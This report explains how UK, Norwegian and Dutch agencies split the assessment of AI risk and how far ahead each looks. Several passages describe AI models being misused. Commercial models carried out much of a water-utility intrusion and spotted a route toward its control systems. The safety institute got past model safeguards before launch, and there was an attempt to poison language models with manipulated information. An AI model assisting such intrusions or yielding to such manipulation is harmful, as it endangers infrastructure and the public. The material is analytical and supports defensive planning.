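# How governments divide the assessment of AI risk among intelligence, cyber-security and civil-protection agencies

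## Which agencies assess national risks, and how far ahead each looks

In a national risk assessment, a government ranks the emergencies that could strike the country by their likelihood and potential harm. Artificial intelligence fits such rankings badly because it usually changes the likelihood or severity of another emergency, such as a cyber attack or the release of a dangerous pathogen, rather than being the emergency itself. The evidence about it is also scattered across government.

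Four kinds of body hold most of that evidence. Intelligence and security services watch hostile states and people. Cyber-security agencies look for weaknesses in computer systems and help owners fix them. Civil-protection bodies plan for disruption whatever its cause. AI institutes, which governments began to set up in 2023, test what AI models can do. These bodies have different legal powers, write for different readers and look different distances ahead. The period that an agency's assessment covers, called its assessment horizon, can run from a few days to twenty years.

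### What each body may collect, and for whom

The United Kingdom, for example, has a body of each kind. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) may gather information on the "actions or intentions" of people outside the British Islands, but only for the sake of national security, the country's economic well-being or the fight against serious crime. Its chief must ensure that it obtains only what that work requires. It needs a warrant, normally from a minister, to enter or interfere with property, and the warrant lapses after six months unless the minister renews it. MI5, the domestic security service, may likewise obtain only what its functions require, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

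These services write mainly for ministers and officials, so the public mostly gets speeches and summaries. MI5 has teams that study how the UK's adversaries might act over the next five years. Its head, Ken McCallum, said in October 2026 that those teams see the period shrinking as AI speeds up, according to El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic report that draws on Politico.

The same Act gives GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, two roles. It may intercept communications and interfere with equipment, for much the same restricted purposes as MI6. It may also advise other organisations and the general public on how to protect information, without that restriction of purpose. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-security agency, gives this advice. Because it is part of GCHQ, it can draw on secretly collected intelligence and still publish guidance for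 a hospital or a water company. Not every country combines the two roles in one agency; the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for example, belongs to a civilian department. The Act sets no forecast period for protective advice. Much of what cyber-security agencies publish concerns known flaws or current attacks, so they usually look only a short way ahead, though some also issue forecasts that reach a year or more ahead.

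Civil-protection bodies depend much less on their own secret information. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk listed in the UK has an owner, usually a ministry, that estimates its likelihood and impact, and outside experts then challenge the estimate. The result is a classified assessment with a public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), written for people who prepare for emergencies in local services, businesses and charities. Officials assess accidents and natural disasters over five years and malicious acts over two.

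AI institutes have the weakest legal basis of the four. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has access to unreleased models because their developers agree to provide it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that, as of August 2026, the government had not announced any requirement for companies to submit models for testing. The institute works mostly for other parts of government. A minister told the UK Parliament that it draws on the NCSC's expertise and shares a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Its direct evidence comes from the models it is given, so that evidence is only slightly ahead of the public's. Anything it says about models two years from now is extrapolated from a capability trend, the measured change over time in what AI models can do.

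### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Agencies use the terms "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk", which people mix up in ordinary speech. Even specialists use them inconsistently. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists definitions of "threat" that range from any potentially harmful event to the likelihood that a harmful event occurs. Security services use "threat" more narrowly, and in a threat assessment they judge which actors intend harm and what those actors are able to do. A vulnerability assessment covers how exposed systems and organisations are to harm, whoever might cause it. Risk is the broadest of the three terms, and NIST treats it as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens.

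To estimate the likelihood of a malicious act, UK assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability. They express the likelihood as the percentage chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" (the worst plausible version of the event) happens at least once in two years. They separately score the impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, loss of essential services and economic damage, and combine these into one score. A threat assessment therefore supplies only part of the likelihood estimate and none of the impact score.

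AI makes capability, one of the terms in this method, harder to assess. Intelligence services could traditionally learn what a group was able to do by watching it. If the group can pay an AI company for skills it lacks, its capability depends on what the company's model can do and whether the group can get access to it. Watching the group last year would not have shown either of these things. With capability split into these two parts, an assessment of AI risk has to answer five questions.

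| Question | Who normally holds most of the answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI models do? | AI institutes | Tests of models, some before release |
| Who can get them? | Nobody in full: AI companies see their customers, AI institutes test safeguards | Company records, attempts to get round safeguards |
| Who intends harm? | Intelligence and security services | Secret sources, intercepted communications |
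| What is exposed? | Cyber-security agencies, together with the owners of the systems | Technical inspections, incident reports |
| What would follow? | Civil-protection bodies | Ministries' data, modelling, expert judgement |

The third question assumes that someone intends harm. Planners in this field use "hazard" for harm without a hostile actor, such as a flood. A badly behaved AI system doesn't fit well into either category. A year earlier, McCallum said in The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never "mean" to.

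### One attack on a water utility, five questions

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility in Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials, and a second firm analysed more than 350 items from them for Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026). The attacker used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude also identified a server that connected the office network to the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The attacker then tried to guess the password but failed, and as far as Dragos could tell never reached the control systems.

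According to Dragos, the models contributed no new technique and nothing specific to industrial control systems. They applied publicly known methods quickly, and cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. Dragos sells security for industrial systems, which is a reason for some caution about its advice that utilities need more monitoring. Its finding about capability is more credible because it is modest. But that finding describes models on sale in the winter of 2025–26 and needs to be checked again with each new release, which an AI institute can do and a water company can't.

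The attacker used ordinary commercial models. Any safeguards they had did not stop the attacker, according to evidence from a private firm that found the attacker's files. An institute can test safeguards in advance but may be unable to act on the results. In a June 2026 Lords debate, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch and that the company had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had run tests before launch.

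Dragos found no overlap between the attacker and any group it tracks, and no sign that the attacker had set out to reach control systems. The model identified that target during the intrusion, through its own survey of the network. Even a perfect list of groups hostile to water supplies would therefore not have included this attacker. Such lists are still worth keeping. WaterISAC (2026), the US water sector's information-sharing body, told its members that the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment names China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure networks and reports that criminals and activists have become more aggressive. That assessment covers the whole world, though, and Tisdale (2026), in testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, asked for a yearly intelligence assessment devoted to water.

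Individual utilities hold most of the information about weaknesses in US water systems. US law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their own weaknesses and to review the assessment every five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). The utilities then certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. Smaller systems are exempt. They make up 81% of the systems that serve residents all year but supply only 7% of the customers. Compliance among the larger systems is poor. In 2024 the EPA announced that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were breaking basic requirements. In the same year its inspector general examined 1,062 of the larger systems and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, which serve about 26.6 million people.

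A successful attack on a water system might do little damage. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, described an attack after which a water system temporarily stopped pumping at one station and had its staff run things by hand. Most water networks do not connect to one another, so a failure stays local, though it can still affect millions of customers. British planners recently raised the impact rating for a major failure of water supply to 5, the top of the scale, after further analysis of the effects on other services. They also added a separate scenario for a cyber attack on water infrastructure. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) warns that an outage lasting weeks, or affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, could overwhelm the standard response of tankers and bottled water. The authorities might then consider moving people to areas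 that have water.

None of these agencies has enough information to assess the whole risk alone. The AI institute knows that a model can build intrusion tools, but not whether anyone has aimed one at a waterworks. The intelligence service has no reason to know which utilities kept a default password. The cyber-security agency may know that, but not how long the local hospital can operate without water. The civil-protection planner knows about the hospital, but relies on the other three for nearly all the information needed to estimate the likelihood.

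### Why the horizons differ

An assessment is useful only if it looks at least as far ahead as it takes to carry out the decision it informs. A warning can help even a day before an attack. On 7 April 2026 the EPA (2026), the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency jointly warned water systems about an "urgent and ongoing" threat from attackers affiliated with Iran, and operators could act on some of that warning the same day. Patching normally takes weeks or months, because somebody has to test the fix and find a time to take equipment out of service. Replacing equipment takes longer still, so a forecast of next month's attacks is little help in deciding whether to do it. Old control systems often cannot run modern security software, and upgrading them takes capital and planning that smaller utilities often lack, as *Securing the Future of Water* (2025), a set of recommendations for the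 US water sector, points out.

How far ahead an assessment looks also depends on how quickly its evidence becomes outdated. The UK Government judges malicious risks over two years instead of five because malicious threats "can change much more quickly". Until 2023, its risk register also judged accidents and natural disasters over two years, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the change to a longer period. The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an earlier security risk assessment that looked twenty years ahead. The government now covers slow-moving problems in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), and officials class the evolving impact of AI among them.

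These two considerations conflict in the water case. A cyber attack on a utility falls under the two-year horizon, but replacing the control systems that make it possible may well take longer than two years. The different horizons also slightly distort comparisons between risks. Suppose an attack has a 3% chance of happening at least once in two years, which gives it a likelihood score of 3 out of 5 in the register (the band from 1% to 5%). At the same steady rate, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.97^2.5, or about 7%, which would give it a score of 4. The Cabinet Office plots both kinds of risk on one chart so that readers can compare them directly, but an attack and a flood with the same score do not have the same chance of happening in a given year.

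An agency's assessment horizon is how far ahead it looks in calendar time. AI researchers use the word "horizon" differently, to mean task length, which is how long a skilled human would need for the longest tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a task length of eight hours at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself might finish them in minutes. Task length is not a forecast, but it has been growing, with a doubling time short enough that a two-year assessment has to allow for several doublings.

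### The case for specialised agencies

Risk assessment is spread across many agencies, and governments have good reasons for not merging them.

The first reason to keep the agencies separate is to protect secret sources. Informants and intercepts stay useful only while few people know of them, and British law lets an intelligence service disclose information only so far as its work, national security or criminal justice requires. A merged agency would have to either share the secrets with hundreds more people or restrict access internally, which would recreate the division. Information about vulnerabilities also needs protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that if utilities had to send their assessments to a central body, the collection could itself become a target for attackers. Not collecting them centrally is therefore partly a security measure.

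Technical skill is just as hard to pool. Testing an unreleased model and recruiting an informant have almost nothing in common, and a manager who judges one well will probably judge the other poorly. An institute that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily must also keep their trust, which might be harder inside an agency that can spy or prosecute.

Independence is another consideration. The heads of MI6 and GCHQ have a legal duty to ensure that their agencies do nothing to further the interests of a political party. In practice, it may matter more that the assessor does not have to fund the response. A ministry that would have to pay for the remedy has a motive to find the risk small, and a US official interviewed for the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* said that leaders may be reluctant to accept responsibility for a risk without the resources to match. An agency that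 neither owns a waterworks nor pays for its repairs has less to lose by reporting bad news about it. Having separate agencies also makes it less likely that one error will reach every reader, as it would in a single merged assessment.

A specialised agency also knows its audience. The day after Dragos published the Monterrey findings, WaterISAC sent utilities a summary, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), written in terms that a plant's security staff could act on. A minister deciding whether to fund new control systems needs a different document, and a single text would probably not suit either reader.

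All of this supports separate collection and expertise, but it is a weaker argument against having someone combine the agencies' findings. The UK has given that job to the AI Threat Assessment Centre, which is inside MI5, as CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reported in October 2026. Where nobody has that job, a risk can go unmanaged even when each agency does its own work properly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2025) describes an Eastern European government whose first assessment across all ministries found risks that no department was managing.

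## Norway's three annual reports and its separate civil-protection analysis

Norway's three security services each publish an annual report, and in 2026 all three came out on 6 February. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2026* (2026) covers threats from abroad. The Police Security Service's (PST) *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) covers threats inside the country, such as foreign spies, saboteurs and terrorists. The National Security Authority's (NSM) *Risiko 2026* (2026) covers the weaknesses that such people could exploit and how to reduce them.

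None of the reports assesses the risk to a particular organisation. PST asks each organisation to do this itself by listing its assets (anything whose loss would hurt it), deciding which of the published threats apply and looking for its own weaknesses. A fourth body, the Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB), is responsible for planning for disruption of every kind and publishes separately.

### From threats to weaknesses

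The Intelligence Service answers to the Chief of Defence, although its work also covers civilian matters. PST answers to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, and it both assesses threats and investigates crimes against national security. NSM, which is a separate directorate, unlike Britain's NCSC, advises and inspects organisations and tests their defences. It also runs a national warning system for attacks on digital infrastructure and coordinates the response to serious attacks. Its report, Risiko, takes much of its description of the attackers from the other two services and adds advice on protection.

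PST and NSM both discuss a 2025 attack on a dam at Bremanger, in western Norway, but draw different lessons from it. A pro-Russian group of politically motivated hackers got into a control panel through a remote connection and changed its settings. The valves stood open for four hours and released about 500 litres of water a second, some 7 million litres in all. NSM treats the attack as a warning about control systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, and adds that the same kind of attack could be serious at a more important site. PST, which discusses it under influence operations, calls the attack unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage, but notes that it drew considerable attention once the group publicised it on social media. Both readings are reasonable, but an operator who read only one of them might overlook either its remote connections or the publicity an attack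 can attract.

All three reports look roughly a year ahead. The Intelligence Service stopped editing *Focus* on 23 January 2026, two weeks before publication. The previous edition, the Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2025* (2025), closed on 24 January 2025, so each edition has to last about a year. PST doesn't say when it stopped adding new evidence to its assessment. NSM draws mostly on incidents and tests from 2025, and its AI forecast is for 2026.

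PST's forecasts for 2026 extended almost eleven months ahead in February, but less than three by October. By early October, the information in Focus was also more than eight months old and predated every AI model released after January.

### AI in the 2026 reports

PST's and NSM's assessments overlap most on cyber attacks. According to PST, state hackers can use AI at every stage of a data breach, which reduces the need for human operators. They can also use it to make fake images, videos, text or audio that support a false identity. PST expects that in 2026 Norwegian organisations will face cyber operations from state actors "in which AI plays a key role". NSM writes that both agencies expect Norwegian organisations to face operations that year in which AI tools play an important part, but it does not limit this to states. It also says new technology gives skilled attackers more options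 and lets less skilled ones carry out operations that used to require more expertise.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because the two reports' judgements are probably not independent. NSM builds on the threats that the other services describe, and it presents the forecast as one it shares with PST. NSM supports the forecast with an operation in 2025 that Chinese attackers reportedly ran almost entirely with AI. It also describes a worldwide trend towards using AI in phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malicious software.

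The forecast is also hard to check. PST does not define a "key role", and a handful of operations would be enough to make the forecast true. Victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used. Investigators of the attack on the Monterrey water utility knew about the AI models because they had the attacker's own files.

Attackers may not need much help from AI. In several tests in 2025, NSM tried to break into the office systems of state bodies, and in the great majority of cases it gained complete control. It kept finding the same weaknesses, such as poor administrator passwords and passwords reused across machines. NSM tests only organisations that fall under Norway's Security Act and ask for a test, so the results may not be typical. But publicly known methods are enough to exploit such weaknesses, and the AI models in Monterrey applied methods of this kind quickly. If the Monterrey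 case is typical, AI would mainly increase the number of attacks on Norwegian organisations, without attackers having to discover anything new.

NSM's *Risiko 2024* (2024) had a section on opportunities and vulnerabilities in AI, and its *Risiko 2025* (2025) had one on how attackers exploit AI. The contents list for 2026 has no separate AI section, and AI comes up under technological development and trends in cyber attacks instead. NSM may now regard AI as an ordinary part of an attack, though a contents list is weak evidence for that.

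The Intelligence Service gives more detail on influence operations, reporting that Russian actors already use AI to produce text, images, video and sound on a large scale. They have made fake videos that imitate news organisations and state leaders during European elections, and have cloned the voices of experts and academics. Someone has also targeted Western language models themselves, trying to feed them manipulated information so that their answers would suit Russian interests. The Intelligence Service does not report whether any of these attempts worked, and somebody would have to test the models to find out.

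The Norwegian Intelligence Service's most serious claim about AI concerns biological weapons. Its chapter on weapons technology, *A global technology and arms race* (2026), explains that AI combined with advanced biotechnology and large data sets makes it possible to design new toxic substances and microorganisms. AI tools could generate recipes for toxic substances that standard analyses would not detect and that commercial suppliers could provide. States could also search genetic data for traits specific to a target population, to make agents that harm only certain people or certain food production.

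The Intelligence Service gives no date or likelihood for any of this. Focus covers the coming year, but a health planner can't tell from this passage whether to prepare for such an agent in 2026 or in the 2030s. The passage is still useful as a warning about what to look into. To rank the risk against, say, a pandemic, a planner would need at least a rough probability.

Of the three agencies, only PST discusses in detail how extremists in Norway might use AI. It states that Islamist extremists will use AI to translate propaganda and to make videos and images. Only a small proportion of this propaganda is available in Norwegian so far, and PST expects extremists to translate more of it. It is less certain about attack planning, writing that Islamist extremists may use chatbots and that right-wing extremists may use AI tools, mainly to gather information.

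| Service | What AI changes | For whom | When, and in what words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Intelligence Service | Fake text, images, video and voices on a large scale | Russian influence operators | Already happening |
| Norwegian Intelligence Service | Design of new toxic substances and microorganisms | States, for the use of genetic data; otherwise unspecified | "Makes it possible" and "could", with no date |
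| PST | Every stage of a data breach, with less need for people | State hackers | "Expect", for 2026 |
| PST | Propaganda and attack planning | Extremists | "Will" for propaganda, "may" for planning |
| NSM | More options and a lower skill requirement for cyber attacks, more convincing phishing | Skilled and less skilled attackers | Expects AI-supported operations in 2026 |

These words are difficult to compare. PST has a standard scale of five terms, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", but uses it only for politically motivated violence. It judges, for example, that there is an even chance that Islamist extremists will attempt an attack in Norway in 2026, and an even chance that right-wing extremists will. For AI in cyber operations, PST instead writes "we expect". This could correspond to "likely", which PST defines as having good reason to expect something, or to "highly likely",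 which it defines as having very good reason. The Intelligence Service also uses words such as "highly unlikely" about the war in Ukraine, but it uses no term as definite in its passage on AI and biological weapons.

### Harm without an attacker

All three services mainly study people who mean harm. PST counts something as a threat only if an actor has both the intention and the capability. The Norwegian Intelligence Service describes its mandate as "threat-oriented". NSM's Risiko is about weaknesses that hostile actors can exploit. An AI system that breaks down or causes unintended damage is therefore outside the main subject of all three reports.

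NSM comes closest to covering such cases. It points out that an incident can have the same consequences whether a hostile actor, a technical fault or a human error caused it. Norway's Digital Security Act, in force since October 2025, requires many providers of essential services such as energy, health care and water to report incidents regardless of cause. They must report any incident that harms the security of their networks and information systems and significantly affects the services they deliver. The first notice is due within 24 hours of discovery, an update within 72 hours, and a full report within a month of the first notice. Providers send these to the regulator for their sector, with a copy to NSM. If a faulty AI system caused a serious outage, NSM could learn of it this way after the damage had occurred, which would help with the next year's assessment.

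DSB's analysis starts from crisis scenarios rather than attackers. The three services expect AI to make familiar attacks easier, so most of what they write about it would fit into that analysis as a driver of existing scenarios, such as a power cut.

However, the annual reports don't contain enough detail for scenario analysis. PST expects several cyber operations to succeed in 2026, but an operation can succeed by stealing documents without anyone losing water or electricity. A civil-protection planner needs to know how likely an attack is to interrupt a service, and for how long. NSM's account of the Bremanger dam contains that kind of detail, but only about one past event.

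The Intelligence Service lists three threat and risk assessments published in the first quarter of each year, and DSB's is not among them. But NSM directs readers to DSB's collection of emergency exercises. An organisation can use these to practise for a loss of service without knowing whether it would be caused by an attacker, with or without AI.

### One launch, three reports

The directors of the three services presented their reports at a single press conference, which the Minister of Defence and the Minister of Justice and Public Security attended. The Norwegian Government (2026) explained that NSM advises on protection against the threats that the other two describe. PST writes that the reports together help create a shared picture of the situation.

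A joint launch can also make the reports look like one document. Three days later, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Oslo Observes Increasing Risks of Sabotage and Cyberattacks Against NATO* (2026) described them as a "joint assessment" under the title of PST's report. This mistake probably does little harm in a summary of the threat from Russia, but it matters more for AI. A reader who takes the three for one agreed text might think that all three services had endorsed the warning about biological weapons, or that PST's scale of probability terms applied to all three reports.

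The services coordinate before publication. NSM's report quotes PST's forecasts for 2026, although both reports came out on the same day, so NSM must have seen the forecasts in advance. The three services and the police also cooperate in a national intelligence and security centre on hybrid threats, in which a state combines methods such as espionage, sabotage and influence operations. The public still gets three separate reports, with no common scale for comparing the dangers they describe.

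### How the petroleum regulator combines them

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) supervises security in the petroleum industry, which accounts for about half of Norway's exports. Norwegian law requires licensed oil companies to maintain security measures and have plans for responding to deliberate attacks. Computer Weekly's *Norway braced for foreign AI cyber attacks on vital petroleum computing* (2026) reports that Havtil published its summary of the three reports on 12 February, six days after their launch. In Havtil's *The threat assessment for Norwegian petroleum activities* (2026), Meriton Agushaj, who works on security there, advised companies to treat the reports as a description of threats and the direction of development, not as "a definitive answer".

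Havtil uses the Intelligence Service's warning that Russia is developing its ability to attack pipelines and cables on the seabed. It also uses PST's account of foreign states surveying Norwegian infrastructure, often through proxies (people or companies with no formal link to the state), and NSM's findings on common weaknesses in security management and industrial control systems. Havtil adds the results of its own inspections of oil companies, which found the same failings in security management that NSM found in other industries.

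Because Havtil knows the petroleum industry, it puts less emphasis than NSM on the age of control systems. NSM writes that many of these systems have run for decades and were designed without cyber security in mind. Havtil told Computer Weekly that old systems are a diminishing problem in petroleum, because most are newer and the older installations are protected. Havtil has some interest in sounding reassuring about an industry it supervises, but Sokratis Katsikas, who directs a Norwegian research centre on cyber security in critical sectors, agreed that old equipment is less common there. He was more concerned about suppliers, through whom an attacker could reach a well-defended company. Equinor, the country's largest oil producer, said it runs a mix of newer and older industrial systems and keeps them strictly separate from its office networks.

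Few of Norway's recorded cyber incidents have been in the petroleum sector, but an oil company can't simply extrapolate from that record. Computer Weekly, citing Risiko 2025, reports that the sector had only 1% of the country's cyber incidents in 2024. The security firm DNV Cyber tracked 21 incidents in Norway in 2025, one of them in petroleum. Criminals were behind most of these incidents, as usual, so the counts are a poor guide to what a hostile state might do during a crisis, which is the main concern of PST and the Intelligence Service.

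Havtil's summary is in places less precise than the original forecasts. PST wrote that several cyber operations were likely to succeed in 2026, but Havtil says PST thinks an increasing number will succeed. The Norwegian word *flere* can mean "several" or "more", which may explain the difference. Havtil also writes that AI "will be a key component in future cyber operations", without giving a year or saying which attackers it means, whereas PST's forecast was about state actors in 2026. A company that read only the summary would not know that PST expected such operations within the current budget year.

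A year earlier, Havtil (2025) had already called attackers' greater use of AI "pivotal" to the threats facing the industry. A company that compares the two years' guidance can see that AI still matters, but not how much more capable attackers have become. The company also has to divide its money between defending against AI-assisted intrusion and protecting its pipelines, and the services give it no common measure for the two.

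Oil companies are adopting AI quickly. Computer Weekly found that the industry was promoting AI mainly as a way to raise efficiency, and that companies were connecting data from their control systems to office systems, cloud services and AI. In the same week, NSM warned about what it calls concentration risk, where purchases that may each be harmless together leave Norway dependent on a few foreign cloud providers. A single oil company can't assess that risk because it doesn't know what everyone else has bought. NSM can see more of the national pattern, but it relies on the companies and Havtil to know which platforms would have to stop production if a cloud service failed.

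Hospitals have a more detailed assessment of AI written for their own sector. *Trusselvurdering 2026* (2026), from the hospital IT provider Sykehuspartner, covers digital threats to the specialist health service and has a separate section on offensive AI. It discusses autonomous systems for breaking into networks, AI-assisted development of malware, and systems that find previously unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. These headings let hospital security staff consider each capability separately, which is difficult with the single sentence in which PST forecasts a "key role" for AI.

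## Joint and parallel warnings about AI in the Netherlands and Germany

On 24 September 2026 seven Dutch organisations signed one statement about AI and cyber attacks. Two of them are intelligence services, the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD). The others are the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL), the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV), the Public Prosecution Service, the police and CIO Rijk, the central government's IT organisation. The Dutch organisations went further than the Norwegian services, which launched three separate reports together. Seven weeks before the Dutch statement, two German agencies had given much the same warning in separate comments to a newspaper.

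### Seven signatures on three pages

The three-page Dutch statement addresses the people who run organisations, not just their technical staff. In it, the agencies warn that AI will make cyber attacks larger, more complex and more frequent, according to AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026). The official English summary, NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, gives their reasons. Attackers mainly use AI to automate or speed up their techniques. They find and exploit weaknesses faster and can stay undetected for longer. AI also lets a wider group of people carry out attacks.

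The signatories add that attackers do not need the most advanced models, because they can already use existing, easily accessible ones. If so, restricting access to the newest models would gain governments little time, and most of the defence has to come from repairing the systems that attackers get into. The attack on the Monterrey water utility supports the agencies' claim, since the attacker used commercial products. But NCSC-NL's summary cites no tests or cases, and none of the seven signatories is an AI institute, so a reader can't tell what evidence the claim rests on.

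The agencies ask directors to immediately get the basics in order, consider whether their security is still adequate, and take "AI signals" seriously. According to a fuller account in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, organisations should replace old systems that no longer receive security updates, and should prepare on the assumption that an attacker will get in. The agencies call it "indefensible" when an attack succeeds because somebody installed an update late or not at all. According to Nieuws.nl's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor gemak cyberaanvallen met AI*, they also ask organisations to report incidents to the police. This is probably partly because police and prosecutors are among the signatories.

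Most of this would have been good advice ten years ago, and the agencies would probably agree, since they argue that AI enlarges long-standing weaknesses. Directors have a new reason to follow it, because a Dutch cyber-security law came into force on 15 August 2026. Esther van Beurden, the deputy national coordinator at NCTV, explained in NPO Radio 1's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor cyberaanvallen door AI* that the law sets standards for critical organisations and makes their directors responsible.

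NCSC-NL's summary advises directors to act now but does not state what period the assessment covers or how quickly the agencies expect the danger to grow. Someone can decide whether to install an update today without that information, but would need it to decide whether to replace an old control system.

### The signatories on their own

Several of the signatories have also spoken or written about AI separately, and their accounts don't quite match.

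Van Beurden said in the same interview that attacks by states and criminals were developing much faster than expected, and that criminals could now carry out far more advanced attacks than before. According to the broadcaster, such attacks were not yet possible with models like ChatGPT, though she expected that to change soon. This is consistent with the joint statement if its claim about ordinary models refers to simpler attacks, such as phishing. But the agencies named no models, and the news agency ANP illustrated their claim with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A director who read both reports could not tell whether ChatGPT is already good enough for an attacker.

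The signatories also differ in how they describe the skill attackers still need. In July two NCSC-NL specialists, Juriaan Spierenburg and Bram van Aggelen, wrote in a blog post quoted in Security.NL's *NCSC* that a good AI model does not immediately turn a computer-illiterate person into an advanced hacker, because directing the model takes some knowledge. In November Marc Kuipers, the national coordinator, said in Blik op nieuws' *NCTV* that AI allows even amateurs to carry out a cyber attack. Both can be right, because a cyber attack need not be advanced, but the difference matters when estimating how many serious attackers there will be next year.

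The police and prosecutors sound calmer in their own cybercrime report for 2026, described in Blik op nieuws' *Politie en OM*. They conclude that AI can increase the speed, scale and effectiveness of cybercrime but does not fundamentally change it. They also describe a growing market in ready-made criminal services, stolen data and technical tools, which lets less skilled offenders carry out complex attacks. This market, rather than AI, may therefore explain some of the fall in the skill attackers need. If so, restricting AI models would do less to keep unskilled attackers out than a reader of the joint statement might expect.

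The intelligence services' separate publications identify attackers more clearly than the joint statement, whose official summary names no hostile country. The MIVD's report for 2025 concerns Russia, which uses AI to automate part of its cyber operations and increase their pace and scale, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Politico. Work that used to take hackers hours now takes seconds. The foreword to the civilian intelligence service's annual report for the same year (AIVD, 2026) is about the ambitions of states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. On 7 October, two weeks after the joint statement, the two services warned that Chinese attacks through edge devices would grow strongly "in the coming years", according to a news list from AIVD. Edge devices are equipment such as routers that connects an internal network to the internet. That warning is more useful than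 the joint statement to a company deciding which equipment to check first.

### AI as a driver of other threats

Three of the seven signatories, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, had already written about AI together at much greater length. In *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (December 2024), they judged that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. They attributed the danger to particular uses of AI and the intentions of its users, rather than to AI itself. They therefore treat AI as a driver of other risks, as the Norwegian services do.

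The analysis also identifies harms that have no attacker, such as discrimination by AI systems that companies and public bodies use in their services, and the Netherlands' growing dependence on a few foreign technology companies. It includes them because it examines the six interests that Dutch national security policy protects, including physical, economic and ecological security, instead of looking at enemies. The Norwegian reports mostly leave these harms out.

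The three agencies also gave some sense of timing. They saw no substantial threat from AI to physical safety in 2024, and did not expect terrorists or criminals to obtain military AI in the next few years. They did not rule out that somebody might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, but cited a test by the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that the language models of the time could not help make biological weapons. Readers of the Dutch analysis can at least ask whether newer models would still fail that test. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's warning about new toxic substances offers no similar reference point.

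In 2024, the agencies found that AI's influence on cyber attacks was not yet clearly visible. Less than two years later, NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026) was the first edition of the country's cyber-security assessment to show that attackers were using AI. It was published on 6 November and covers August 2025 to August 2026. AI mostly played a supporting role, but in some attacks the malware contacted an AI model mid-attack to get new commands or rewrite its own code. The authorities detect only a limited part of China's cyber operations against the Netherlands, so attackers have probably used AI more often than the assessment shows.

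Most of the evidence in that assessment already existed when the seven agencies signed their statement. In September, however, Kuipers explained the timing by saying he did not want to wait for large-scale consequences before warning people. That is a reasonable use of a warning, but it meant directors had to take the urgency largely on trust for six weeks, until NCTV published the supporting evidence.

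According to NCTV's press text on the assessment, the time between the discovery of a weakness and its misuse has fallen in recent years from days to a few hours. Patching usually takes organisations weeks or months, and hardly any could do it within hours for all their equipment. Updating faster still helps, because attackers continue to exploit old weaknesses, but it isn't enough on its own. The joint advice to assume that an attacker will get in is therefore more important than its place in the list suggests.

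The joint statement puts the responsibility on directors, but NCTV wrote in November that small and medium-sized firms cannot raise their defences on their own, and that suppliers, regulators and other public bodies share the responsibility. The government plans to help over the coming year, partly with what it calls a "digital car wash", where organisations could have their systems checked and fix any weaknesses at once.

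Defenders can use AI too, though this can make them dependent on foreign suppliers. According to Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt* (2026), the justice minister, David van Weel, thought protection was still possible because AI also helps defenders find weaknesses, and NCTV wrote that defensive AI might become necessary as attacks speed up. But in June 2026 the US government temporarily barred Anthropic from giving companies and people outside the United States access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NCTV treats this as proof that the risks of digital dependence are real. A Dutch hospital that relied on such a model to find its security weaknesses could suddenly lose access to it, while attackers kept using models they already had.

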